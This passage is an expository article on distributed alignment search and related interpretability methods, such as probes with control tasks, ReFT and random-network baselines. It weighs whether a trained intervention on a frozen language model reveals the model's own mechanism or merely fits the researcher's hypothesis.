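# Training only an intervention while the model stays frozen: what it shows about a network's internal mechanism

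## How an intervention is trained on a frozen model

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It computes each prediction through many layers of intermediate results, which are long lists of unlabeled numbers. Interpretability researchers try to establish what those numbers represent and which of them the model uses. In one standard method, they take a trained model and keep its weights unchanged, which makes it a *frozen model*. They attach a *trained intervention* to it, a small module that changes part of the model's internal state during a run. They then train only this module by gradient descent, which reduces error step by step and is also used to train the model itself.

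The best-known version is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. DAS searches for the part of an internal state that carries a given concept, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. It tests a candidate part by swapping it between two inputs. If the output changes as a hypothesis predicts, researchers usually conclude that the part carries the concept. That conclusion is contested, and much of the dispute concerns easily overlooked details of the procedure.

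### States and subspaces

A transformer, the usual kind of model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it has one vector for each token position. In Alpaca, a model with seven billion weights, each vector has 4,096 entries. An intervention acts at a *site*, which is one layer and one token position, or a set of them.

The vectors at successive layers form the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from this stream and adds its result to it. In *CausalGym*, a benchmark of interpretability methods on English grammar, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) point out that a feature that influences the output must be present at some token position in every layer, because information from the input can reach the output only through the residual stream. This does not determine which position holds the feature, or which part of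 the vector at that position.

A part of the state can be a *linear subspace* instead of a few of the 4,096 entries. A direction in the state is a vector d of length one, and the component of a state h along d is the dot product d·h, a weighted sum of all the entries. Several directions at right angles to each other span a linear subspace, and the components along them make up the part of the state that lies in it. Laird (2024) explains in the teaching post *Distributed Alignment Search* that DAS assumes each variable of interest occupies some linear subspace. This is a substantive assumption about networks, though a common one.

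### Hypotheses and counterfactual pairs

A swap is a test only if a hypothesis predicts its outcome. In DAS the hypothesis is a *high-level causal model*, a small algorithm with named variables that a researcher proposes to describe what the network computes. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) told Alpaca to say yes only if an item costs between two stated amounts. One of their candidate algorithms has two true-or-false variables. The left check is true if the price is above the lower bound, and the right check is true if it is below the upper bound. The algorithm answers "Yes" when both are true.

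Suppose the *base input* is a price of 3.50 with bounds of 1.30 and 8.55. Both checks are true, so the answer is "Yes". The *source input* is a price of 9.50 with the same bounds. The left check is still true, but the right check is false, so the answer is "No". The algorithm is then run on the base input, with one variable set to the value it has for the source input. The answer becomes "No" if that variable is the right check, but stays "Yes" if it is the left check, even though the answer for the source input is "No". The base input, source input and predicted answer together form a *counterfactual pair*.

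Many pairs are simpler than this. In CausalGym, the base might be "The author near the senators", which should continue with "is", and the source "The authors near the senators", which should continue with "are". The two differ in only one feature, so the predicted output after the swap is the source's continuation, "are".

The same operation on the network is an *interchange intervention*, in which the experimenter replaces part or all of an internal state during the base run with its value from the source run. It is obvious which variable to replace in the algorithm, but not what to replace in the network, as a toy example from Geiger and colleagues shows. Their network computes "and" for two inputs coded as 0 or 1. It has two neurons, whose values are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if the neurons sum to more than 1.8. The input (0, 1) gives the neurons (−0.34,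 0.94) and the output "false"; the input (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28) and "true". With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first input variable of the algorithm should produce "true", but swapping the first neuron gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is "false". The test fails even though the network computes "and" correctly and the hypothesis about it is correct, because neither neuron holds an input by itself. If the experimenter rotates the state back by 20 degrees before the swap, the first coordinate is exactly the first input, and swapping it gives the predicted "true".

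In a toy one can read the right rotation off the weights. In a vector of 4,096 entries nobody can, so DAS learns it.

### Distributed alignment search, step by step

The researcher first chooses a site and a subspace size k. In the original method, neither is learned during training, and in practice people try many options. For *RAVEL*, a benchmark about facts such as a city's continent or language, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) intervened at the last token of the city's name and tried all 32 layers of Llama2-7B. Arora and colleagues fixed k at 1 and tried every region of the sentence at every layer. Wu and colleagues removed part of this search with Boundless DAS, a variant that uses gradient descent to learn how many dimensions to swap as well.

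Next the model runs on the base input and on the source input, and the researcher records the two states at the site, h_b and h_s. The swap replaces h_b by

h_b + PP^T(h_s − h_b)

where P is a matrix with k columns, each of length one and at right angles to the others. P^T takes the components of the difference between the two states along those k directions, and P turns them back into a vector of full size. The patched state therefore agrees with the source inside the subspace and with the base everywhere outside it. Geiger and colleagues describe the operation as three moves: rotate both states, exchange the first k coordinates, rotate back. The result is the same, and the rotation is an example of an *alignment map*, the invertible function that re-describes a state so that one part of it can be swapped. The shorter formula has the practical advantage that only k directions need learning.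 For a vector of 512 entries and k = 2 that means about a thousand numbers, where the full rotation matrix has some 262,000.

From the patched state the remaining layers finish the base run as they would any other. This yields a probability for every possible next token, and the loss compares these probabilities with the output y* that the high-level causal model predicts for the pair:

L(P) = − Σ log p(y* | base run with the swap)

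The cross-entropy loss is a sum over the training pairs. A pair adds 1.61 to the loss if the model gives the predicted token a probability of 0.2, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.9.

Gradient descent then needs to know how L would change if P changed slightly. The calculation runs backwards from the output through every layer above the site, using the weights of those layers but leaving them alone, and stops at P. For a single direction d it has a short form. Write Δ for h_s − h_b, and g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the patched state. For one pair, the gradient with respect to d is

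(g·d)Δ + (d·Δ)g

The search depends on two quantities. Δ depends on how the network's states differ between the two inputs, and g depends on which changes at the site would affect the output, whether or not normal inputs ever cause them. After each step, the search rescales d to length one (for larger k, it keeps the columns of P at right angles), then continues with further pairs. The search can get stuck, so Geiger and colleagues, and later Wu and colleagues, ran it from three random initialisations and kept the best result. The network's weights and the algorithm's rules stay fixed throughout, and only the alignment between them changes.

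### One swap by hand

For example, suppose a state consists of two numbers, the learned direction is d = (0.6, 0.8), the base state is (2, 1) and the source state is (0, 5).

The component of the base state along d is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. For the source state it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4. The swap raises the component from 2 to 4 by adding 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) to the base state, so the patched state is (3.2, 2.6).

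The direction at right angles to d is (0.8, −0.6). The base state's component along it is 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1, and the patched state's is 0.8 × 3.2 − 0.6 × 2.6 = 1. The source state's component is −3, and the swap copied none of it. Both entries of the state have changed, and neither input produced the state (3.2, 2.6). A partial swap usually creates such a mixture, and experiments are needed to tell whether the later layers process it as they do ordinary states.

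If the experimenter swaps both components, the patched state is (0, 5). This is *whole-state patching*, which copies the entire state at a site from the source run. In the formula, PP^T becomes the identity matrix, so there is no direction to choose. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) use whole-state patching as their reference for every learned swap at the same site, reasoning that it transfers what the network computed there and involves no learning.

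Whole-state patching takes little compute, but it replaces too much of the state to test many hypotheses. In the price example, a site might hold the results of both checks. Copying all of it would change the answer to "No", whereas the hypothesis about the left check predicts "Yes". Huang and colleagues scored methods half on changing the intended attribute of a city, such as its continent, and half on leaving its other attributes unchanged. On cities and other entities absent from training, whole-state patching scored 40.5% and DAS 56.5%.

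### The score

After training, the researcher fixes P and tries it on counterfactual pairs, preferably ones that played no part in the training. The usual measure is *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of pairs on which the network's output after the swap matches the prediction:

IIA = (number of pairs with matching outputs) / (number of pairs)

Geiger and colleagues define interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as an average over all combinations of base and source inputs, which researchers estimate from a sample. An IIA of 100% means that the network and the algorithm gave the same answer under corresponding swaps on all the inputs tested.

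Lower IIA values need to be compared with a baseline. When Wu and colleagues replaced the learned rotation with a random one, IIA was still about 50% for two of their hypotheses about Alpaca and about 60% for two others, because many swaps leave a yes-or-no answer unchanged. IIA also counts a swap that shifts the output just enough to change the answer the same as one that shifts it much further, although the cross-entropy loss is lower for the larger shift. For that reason, Arora and colleagues measured how far the swap shifts the odds between the two candidate tokens.

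A trained intervention can score poorly even with a large subspace and direct training on the desired output. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for the carry in arithmetic problems with four-digit numbers. The experiment used Boundless DAS with 1,024 training pairs on two post-trained models whose weights were frozen, and the learned subspaces took up about half of the 4,096 dimensions. On 64 held-out pairs, IIA was 1.6% (one pair) for one model and 12.5% (eight pairs) for the other. This failure is hard to interpret because the carry might be at a site the experiment did not try, or in a form that no linear subspace captures.

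### Reading, swapping and retraining

The older way to look for a concept is to train a *probe*, a classifier that predicts a property from internal states without changing the run. A linear probe also learns a direction, and Arora and colleagues put probe directions into the same swap formula as those from DAS. DAS fits its direction to the swap's effect on the output, whereas a probe is trained only on the states and their labels, so the layers above the site don't influence it. Arora and colleagues caution that a probe's high accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model uses the distinction later on.

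The weights are frozen so that investigators can learn what the network was already doing. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights, as does interchange intervention training, a relative of DAS that applies the same kind of loss to the weights so that the network comes to behave like the chosen algorithm. Success with that method describes the network after training.

However, freezing the weights does not by itself make training a way to measure the model. *ReFT* (2024) presents a method that also keeps every weight fixed and edits a learned subspace, with a formula almost identical to that of DAS, but its purpose is to improve performance on new tasks. It computes the new values inside the subspace with a learned function of the current state, whereas DAS copies them from a real source run. On commonsense questions, it beat methods that adjust weights.

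DAS falls between a probe and an adaptation method of this kind. It inserts the network's own values, and the network's own layers turn them into an answer, but an optimiser chose the subspace because swapping it produced the answers that the researcher had specified. Wu and colleagues hold that one is "licensed to claim" that an algorithm is a faithful interpretation of a network if the algorithm's causal mechanisms abstract those of the network under a particular alignment, and they use IIA to measure how closely they do. If a search over alignments ends with an IIA of 95% on new pairs, does that justify the claim that the network computes the variable and uses it, or only the claim that its state contains a subspace through which a trained swap can produce the same answers?

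## The view that a successful trained swap reveals the network's own variable

Geiger and colleagues defend the stronger claim that if a trained swap keeps producing the answers the algorithm predicts, the swapped part is the network's own version of the algorithm's variable.

The claim has an exact form in the theory of causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, present as the foundation for finding algorithms that faithfully simplify a network. Let τ be a function that translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every input x and every state i that an experimenter might set,

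τ(network run on x, with the state set to i) = algorithm run on τ(x), with the variable set to τ(i)

If an algorithm is a correct abstraction of a network, intervening in the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then intervening in the algorithm. Nobody can try every intervention, so researchers try swaps, and they read an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 90% as an abstraction that holds for 90% of swaps on average. Wu and colleagues hold that an IIA of 100% identifies a correct causal structure in the model, "though perhaps not the only correct abstraction".

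### Why a frozen network seems hard to fool

The case for trusting a trained swap starts from the fact that training chooses only which directions to swap. The model's weights stay frozen, so the same weights that process ordinary inputs also turn the patched state into an answer.

The swap can also insert only what the source state contains. The learned directions are the same for every pair, so they cannot store an answer for a particular one, and the swap changes nothing if the two states agree inside the subspace. Take the earlier price example, with a base price of 3.50 and a hypothesis about the left check. A source price of 9.50 should leave the answer at "Yes", but a source price of 1.00 should change it to "No". The same directions can produce both results only if the network's states for 3.50 and 1.00 differ along them in a way that affects the later layers, and the states for 3.50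 and 9.50 do not. A rotation only adds up entries with fixed weights, so any further step, such as turning a difference between two prices into a yes or a no, must happen in the network's own layers, below or above the site.

Third, DAS intervenes on the network, so it cannot give a high score to a property that the later layers ignore, whereas a probe can. Wu and colleagues criticize probing and other methods for relying on observation and often offering no guarantee of faithfulness to the causal mechanism. In their study of Alpaca, they trained on 20,000 examples and tested on 1,000 others, so directions that merely fitted the training pairs would have failed.

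Training an intervention does not always make a frozen network produce the intended answers. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, the unsuccessful search for a carry also scored poorly on the 256 pairs used to choose among three training runs (3.1% for one model and 9.4% for the other), even though the large subspaces gave the optimiser a lot of freedom.

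### Testing a structure and installing one

The importance of freezing is clearest beside *interchange intervention training* (IIT), which *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced. In IIT the researcher decides in advance which part of the network will stand for which variable. Training then performs swaps on those parts and adjusts the network's weights until the outputs match the algorithm's. DAS reverses the roles. If θ stands for the weights and A for the alignment, then

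IIT: choose θ to minimise L(θ, A), with A fixed

DAS: choose A to minimise L(θ, A), with θ fixed

Either method can reach a loss of zero, in which case the algorithm is an abstraction of the network under the alignment A. The methods differ in how that relation arises. After IIT, the experimenters know that the network has the structure because they trained it in. This is useful in its own right. The 2021 paper reports that IIT produced networks that generalised better on systematic tests and were easier to interpret, and *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses IIT to impose a desired causal structure on a network for diabetes patients. But anyone who later searched such a network for that structure would be finding what the experimenters had put there. If a single search could change both θ and A, a good score would not show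 whether the search had found the structure or created it.

In both methods, the hypothesis comes from outside the network. According to *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026), the researcher supplies a causal model or an alignment hypothesis, which is "then tested or imposed". Because DAS freezes the weights, it tests the hypothesis rather than imposing it, at least as far as the weights are concerned.

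### The founding experiments

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a task that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The input is four objects, and the answer is true if (w = x) = (y = z), meaning that both pairs match or neither does. So the answer is true for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) but false for (A, B, C, C). Each object is a random vector. A small three-layer feed-forward network learned the task from 1.92 million examples and reached 100% accuracy, including on vectors it had not seen in training.

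The obvious algorithm works out w = x and y = z separately and then compares the results. Another has only w = x as an intermediate variable, and a third has only the identity of w, leaving the rest to the last step. All three give the right answer for every input, so separating them takes swaps as well as behaviour. In a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS at the first layer reached an IIA of 88% for the two relations when each had one dimension, 97% with two, and 100% with eight, when the two subspaces together fill the layer. For the identity of w, IIA never exceeded 55% at any layer or subspace size, and guessing gives 50%. At the third layer, even the hypothesis with both relations scored about 50%. The optimiser had the same freedom there as at the first layer, so its failure suggests that the high scores depended on what the network had computed.

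Geiger and colleagues compared the learned rotation with two neuron baselines to show why a rotation is necessary. The first gave each variable its own block of neighbouring neurons, and the best blocks they found reached 60%. The second used the assignment of neurons closest to the learned rotation and reached 73%. Some scattered set of neurons might do better, because they did not try every set of 16 neurons out of 32. They estimated that this would take about 600 million seconds, or 19 years, compared with 502 seconds for DAS.

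A subspace could also reach a high IIA for w = x by encoding the identities of w and x but not whether they are equal. Swapping it would copy both identities from the source, and later layers could then compute whether they match. To test for this, Geiger and colleagues kept the learned rotation fixed and trained a second one inside the subspace to find the identity of w. The second rotation scored no better than chance, and they concluded that the network encodes the equality relation itself, abstracted from the objects being compared.

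Their second experiment used BERT, a language model with 12 layers and vectors of 768 entries, which they trained further on the MoNLI benchmark until it made no errors. Each example is a pair of sentences that differ in one word, and the model must decide whether the first sentence entails the second. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car". Negation reverses the relation, so "The people are not playing sitars" does not entail that they are not playing instruments. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the differing word in the first sentence entails its replacement in the second, and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. It flips the answer if they do.

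At layer 9, with 256 dimensions for each variable, IIA was 100%. At layer 7 it was 67% at best, and the closest assignment of neurons managed 51%. (For the search over blocks of neurons, the paper prints the same nine scores as for the equality network. This looks like a copying error, so that comparison is best ignored.)

This time the second rotation succeeded. Inside the subspace for entailment, Geiger and colleagues could find the identity of a single word with an IIA of 97% to 98%. The apparent entailment variable was, in their words, a "data structure" of two word identities. This result, from the method's inventors, seriously qualifies the claim. A variable can get a perfect score even if the network holds only that variable's inputs at the site and combines them later. The second search can reveal this only if someone thinks of the right inputs to look for.

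The scores from both experiments also come from training pairs, and each is the best of three runs. Geiger and colleagues set aside other pairs for testing, including 19,200 for the equality task, but they report those results only as curves during training. The Alpaca study is the better source for exact figures on unseen pairs.

### Boundless DAS and the price task

To study a model of Alpaca's size, Wu and colleagues first had to deal with the choice of subspace size. For a state with 1,024 entries, plain DAS would in principle need a separate run for every size from 1 to 1,024. Boundless DAS rotates the whole state, numbers the rotated coordinates, and learns where the block of coordinates for each variable begins and ends. A sharp boundary would give gradient descent nothing to work with, because a tiny shift in it usually changes no coordinate. During training the boundary is therefore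 soft. If the block runs from a to b, coordinate number j gets the weight

m_j = σ((j − a)/β) × σ((b − j)/β)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a "temperature" that sets how soft the boundary is. The patched coordinate is m_j times the source value plus (1 − m_j) times the base value.

Suppose a = 0 and b = 400. At the initial temperature, β = 50, coordinate 390 has a weight of 0.55 and coordinate 410 a weight of 0.45, so the swap blends the two runs almost equally near the boundary. Training gradually lowers β to 0.1, and the two weights move to 1 and 0. For the final test, Wu and colleagues round every weight to 0 or 1, which makes the operation an ordinary swap. In the successful runs, each variable occupied 5% to 10% of the space. This flexibility requires a full rotation matrix, which has 16.8 million entries for Alpaca.

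Alpaca answered 85% of the price questions correctly. Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly. Two use boundary checks. The third computes the midpoint between the bounds and answers "Yes" if the price is close enough to it. The fourth passes the two bounds on as a single interval and compares the price with it at the end.

| Intermediate variable | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
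|---|---|---|
| Left check only | 90% | about 50% |
| Left and right checks | 86% | about 50% |
| Midpoint of the bounds | 70% | about 60% |
| Both bounds as one interval | 72% | about 60% |

The boundary checks beat their baseline by 36 to 40 points, and the other two do so by 10 to 12. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca solves the task *because* it implements an algorithm with such checks. The first two rows are compatible, since an algorithm with both checks includes the left check. Each figure is the highest across all the layers and token positions they tried.

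It is odd on this reading that the IIA of 90% is higher than Alpaca's own accuracy, meaning that the swapped runs gave the predicted answer more often than ordinary runs gave the right one. Wu and colleagues suggest that a swap can put the model in a better state. IIA also reached 71% on inputs that Alpaca got wrong, which they take as a sign that the same mechanism is at work and narrowly fails. But one would also expect both results if the trained swap influenced the output more strongly than the model's own computation does, and IIA alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

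The transfer tests are more persuasive. Here Wu and colleagues kept the learned rotation and changed the prompt:

- They trained on the bracket from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars and tested on 2.51 to 5.51. IIA for the left check was 94% on the first and 95% on the second.
- They put one of twenty unrelated sentences in front of the instruction, such as "Koalas start each day with a long nap." IIA for both checks was 83%, and Alpaca's accuracy on these prompts was 84%.
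- They asked for "True" and "False" in place of "Yes" and "No". IIA was again 83%.

Of these tests, the change of output words is the hardest to explain away. A direction that only raised the probability of "Yes" would not help when the answer has to be "True". The swap transferred less well in the top layers at the last token, which fits the idea that the model converts a general result into a specific word only at the end. An alignment trained on a randomly initialised model of the same size failed all of these tests.

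The evidence still comes from a single family of tasks. Wu and colleagues say they struggled to find other reasoning tasks that models of that size could do well. They add that failing to find a variable does not prove it is absent, and that a study can compare only the algorithms someone has proposed.

### How researchers draw the conclusion in 2026

Newer studies often infer a mechanism from the score in a single sentence. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) states that an IIA of 1.0 "means we have found the variable" that can flip every held-out example. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), Trinley, Alabi and colleagues write that a high IIA means the causal hypothesis "is faithfully implemented".

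In Trinley and colleagues' study, the text introduces a technician who uses "they", then a customer who uses "she", and the model must fill in the pronoun when the technician comes up again. It might use the pronoun that the text gave the technician (binding), repeat the latest pronoun (recency) or follow the stereotype that technicians are men. The researchers trained Boundless DAS for each hypothesis in six models and found a subspace for all three in every model. In OLMo-2-7B, IIA in the best layers was 94% for binding, 67% for stereotype and 64% for recency. They take these subspaces to reveal the model's own mechanisms and conclude that the three coexist and compete.

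Binding may be a separate mechanism, since a network can run several at once, but two of the paper's own checks count against this. The rotations for binding and stereotype tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, so the two behaved like one overlapping subspace. The paper also fitted a weighted mixture of the three mechanisms to the models' actual pronoun choices. For OLMo-2-7B, the mixture matched those choices with a similarity of 0.961 out of 1, with or without binding. So binding, the variable with the highest swap score in that model, added nothing to the account of what the model ordinarily does. The mixture is a crude model, so this isn't decisive, but the same pattern would appear if the network could respond to binding without ordinarily using it.

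Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, rely less on the score itself. They froze all the weights of Gemma4-12B-it, a model that accepts text and images, and gave it additions and subtractions with results up to 99. DAS learned 22 of 3,840 dimensions in which swapping in the values from another problem should make the model write that problem's result in full. The swap succeeded in 69.3% to 86.2% of cases, depending on the operation and whether the problem came as text or an image. This is a much harder target than a yes or no, because there are up to a hundred possible results.

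Juan and colleagues then used the subspace to make a new prediction. Nine of its dimensions line up with the directions that the output layer uses to choose the next digit, and the other 13 have no direct effect on that layer's output. They took the nine from a run whose result was, say, 52, and the 13 from a run whose result was 57. If the 13 store the whole number for use in later digits, the model should write 5 and then 7. It produced the second run's result in 69.2% of such cases, compared with 8.9% when the 13 came from an unrelated number. Training had rewarded swaps of the whole result but had not targeted this division between the current digit and the next, so their conclusion that the model forms the number before writing it out has support beyond a fitted score. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) similarly argues that a learned subspace should yield predictions that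 a mere fit would not, and it counts only the margin by which DAS beats baselines such as a random subspace.

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) word their conclusion more carefully. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, they asked models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. One hypothesis was that the model has one variable for the difference between the numerals and another for the difference between the units. A rival hypothesis was that the model first converts each quantity to a common scale. On 1,000 held-out examples, IIA was highest for the two differences at every layer they report for Qwen3-4B-Base, although the rival also scored above chance. They conclude that interventions on the differences steer the output more effectively than the alternatives they tested, and they say that DAS does not fully identify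 the components that carry out the computation. The DAS result also has less to do with heuristics than their title suggests, because in logarithms the two differences add up to exactly the margin that decides the correct answer. The swap test therefore bears on which intermediate quantities the model uses, but not on whether it combines them exactly or roughly. The evidence for rough rules comes mainly from the models' errors.

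### What the fixed weights guarantee

Freezing the model guarantees only that the experiment does not change its weights. Any structure that DAS finds therefore cannot come from altered weights, as it can after IIT.

Freezing the model doesn't make the search neutral, because the loss rewards whatever directions produce the predicted answers, and researchers then report the best of several runs and sites. Testing on held-out pairs exposes directions that work only on the training data, but not directions that produce the right answers for a reason other than the hypothesis, because these work on new pairs too.

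Freezing the weights also does not limit the network to states that it would reach by itself, because the weights return an output for any vector. In the small "and" network of Geiger and colleagues, none of the four possible inputs brings the first neuron above 0.94. If an experimenter sets it to 1.34 while the network runs on the input (0, 1), the two neurons sum to 2.28, which is above the threshold of 1.8, and the network outputs "true". The network computes this output with its own weights, but from a state that no input produces. DAS copies values from real runs, but a partial swap, like the one worked by hand earlier, can still combine them into such a state.

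## The view that the trained part can learn the task itself

Even when a network is frozen, the module attached to it can learn during an experiment. Researchers first met this problem with probes. A probe trains on thousands of labelled examples, so it could score well by learning to tell nouns from verbs itself, even if the network doesn't already separate them. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself.

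### Arbitrary labels for probes

Hewitt and Liang worked with ELMo, an early language model, and a corpus in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For their *control task*, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. For example, "pizza" might always be tagged as a past-tense verb. These tags don't reflect English grammar, so a probe can get them right only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. A probe's *selectivity* is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

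They made a second control for a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. In this control, each word had an arbitrary rule that attached it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
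| Part of speech, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the one with a hidden layer learns arbitrary tags nearly as well. Its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo had learned parts of speech. On dependencies, the same probe did slightly better with arbitrary rules than with real ones. Dropout, the most popular way of constraining a probe, did not reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer to ten units did.

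These scores are on sentences that the probes had not seen in training. A control task has no general rule behind it, but words keep the same arbitrary tags in new sentences, so a probe that has memorised each word's tag can still use what it memorised. Testing on held-out sentences can therefore show that a probe has memorised whole sentences, but not that it has memorised the tags of individual words.

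Control tasks assume that the control score reflects only what the probe itself can learn. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation really encodes the property. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a prompt-based probe that reached 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, although other tests in the same paper had ranked it as the most selective probe. The paper concludes that the assumption may not hold. A random tag depends on the word, so the tag is easier to learn if the network's state makes the word easy to recognise. A control task therefore measures what a probe can learn from that network's states. The same qualification applies to a swap, where the result also depends on the network's later layers.

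### How much freedom a swap has

The worry is more direct with DAS, because its loss rewards what IIA then measures. Rozner and Shain (2026) argue in *Perturbation* that methods that train and evaluate on the same metric risk recovering the researcher's hypothesis rather than the representations they are meant to find.

Using the same directions for every pair does not rule out the trained part learning the task itself. A linear probe also applies the same weights to every word, and it still learned 71.2% of the arbitrary tags. The swap formula reads the source state in a similar way, since P^T h_s is a set of k weighted sums like those in a linear probe. P then writes these sums into the base state. DAS is more constrained than a probe because it reads and writes with the same directions and because frozen layers produce the answer.

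One can count the freedom that remains. The matrix P has kd entries for a subspace of k dimensions in a state with d entries. Requiring columns of length one at right angles to each other removes k(k+1)/2 degrees of freedom. Turning the columns within the subspace leaves the swap unchanged, which removes another k(k−1)/2. The number of free parameters is therefore

kd − k² = k(d − k)

In the BERT experiment on entailment, k was 256 and d was 768, so the subspace had 256 × 512 = 131,072 free parameters. For the algorithm with two variables, Geiger and colleagues trained two such subspaces at once, which raises the count to 196,608. They trained on 24,000 pairs, each with one of two possible answers. In the price experiment, a variable that occupies 5% of Alpaca's state has about 800,000 free parameters, compared with 20,000 training examples. Even a single direction in a vector of 4,096 entries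 has 4,095 free parameters, and Arora and colleagues trained each of their directions on 400 examples.

Surplus parameters make it possible for an intervention to memorise its training pairs, but the parameter count overstates this risk. A parameter matters only if the states of real inputs differ along the directions it controls and the later layers respond to those differences. In the failed search for a carry in arithmetic, the intervention had about four million free parameters for 1,024 training pairs, and IIA on new pairs was still very low.

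### New behaviour from frozen weights

*ReFT*, the adaptation method mentioned earlier, shows that training an intervention can give a frozen model abilities that it did not display before. In the notation used for DAS, its main version replaces a state h by

h + P(Wh + b − P^T h)

ReFT replaces the term P^T h_s in DAS with Wh + b. Training fits the matrix W and the vector b along with P, so ReFT learns both which subspace to use and what to write into it.

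ReFT's gains undercut any argument that a model was already doing a task simply because its weights were frozen. The frozen layers of a large network evidently respond in useful ways to states produced by training. These gains do not show that DAS can do everything ReFT can, because DAS does not learn what to write. ReFT's success is also ambiguous, because the model may already have had the knowledge and only needed help applying it to the new task. Finding out what DAS can achieve with its more limited freedom requires testing it on a task that the network does not perform.

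### Arbitrary labels for swaps

CausalGym tests whether the trained intervention can learn the task itself. In one of its tasks, the network must continue a sentence with "he" or "she". The control keeps the same two classes of sentences but makes "dog" the required continuation for one class and "give" for the other. Arora and colleagues train the intervention again on these arbitrary labels. They measure its effect as a log odds-ratio, which is how far the intervention shifts the odds between the two candidate words. Selectivity is the effect on the real labels minus the effect on the arbitrary ones.

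For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, DAS had an average effect of 9.95 and a selectivity of 2.48. So at the sites where DAS had its largest real effect, its effect on "dog" and "give" averaged at least 7.47. A shift of that size multiplies the odds by about 1,750. The network presumably has no mechanism that continues sentences about men with "dog", yet swapping a single trained direction can make it behave as if it had one. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage over other methods comes from its access to the model's outputs during training.

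The table gives selectivity for DAS and two methods that don't use the outputs. These are a linear probe and difference in means, which subtracts the average state of one class from that of the other.

| Size of model (parameters) | DAS | Linear probe | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 70 million | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.15 |
| 160 million | 2.93 | 3.27 | 2.34 |
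| 410 million | 3.96 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| 1.4 billion | 2.99 | 4.08 | 3.21 |
| 6.9 billion | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

The probe is more selective than DAS in models with 160 million parameters or more. Rozner and Shain say that DAS is on average less selective than even difference in means, but these averages support this only for the three largest of the nine models. In a later reading of the benchmark's per-task tables, DAS is more selective than whole-state patching on the median task only at the two smallest model sizes.

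Comparing methods by selectivity requires care because the control is harder for some than for others. A probe learns to separate the two classes of sentence, and changing the output words doesn't change those classes. The probe's direction therefore stays essentially the same, and there is no reason swapping it should favour "dog". The probe's selectivity is high partly because it was not trained on the control outputs.

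The measure also depends on the odds before the swap. Suppose the network initially gives "is" 50 times the probability of "are", and the swap makes "are" 1,000 times as probable as "is". The log odds-ratio is 3.9 + 6.9 = 10.8. If "dog" and "give" start out equally probable and a trained swap also ends at 1,000 to 1, the effect is only 6.9. The selectivity is then 10.8 − 6.9 = 3.9, even though both swaps end at the same odds. A trained swap can therefore have a selectivity of two or three even if it reaches arbitrary words about as easily as the right ones.

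The control shows that training DAS can create the link from a concept to an output, but it leaves open whether training can also create the concept. The sentences about men and those about women remain separate classes, and the network's states must still differ between them for a swap to work. In the gradient given earlier, (g·d)Δ + (d·Δ)g, the control changes only g, the effect of the state on the loss, and not Δ, the difference between the states. A closer parallel to Hewitt and Liang's design would assign individual words to the two classes at random. Arora and colleagues say they couldn't copy that design exactly, because the labels in CausalGym already depend on which words the input contains.

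### Untrained networks

Another way to find out what a method contributes is to apply it to a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general case for this test. The title refers to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to emotional situations. The equivalent for a neural network is to run the whole analysis on a network with random weights and see whether it still produces an explanation.

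The paper turns this into a statistical test. The researcher calculates a score T for the trained network and repeats the analysis on B networks of the same design with random weights. The p-value, which is small if random networks rarely score as well, is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

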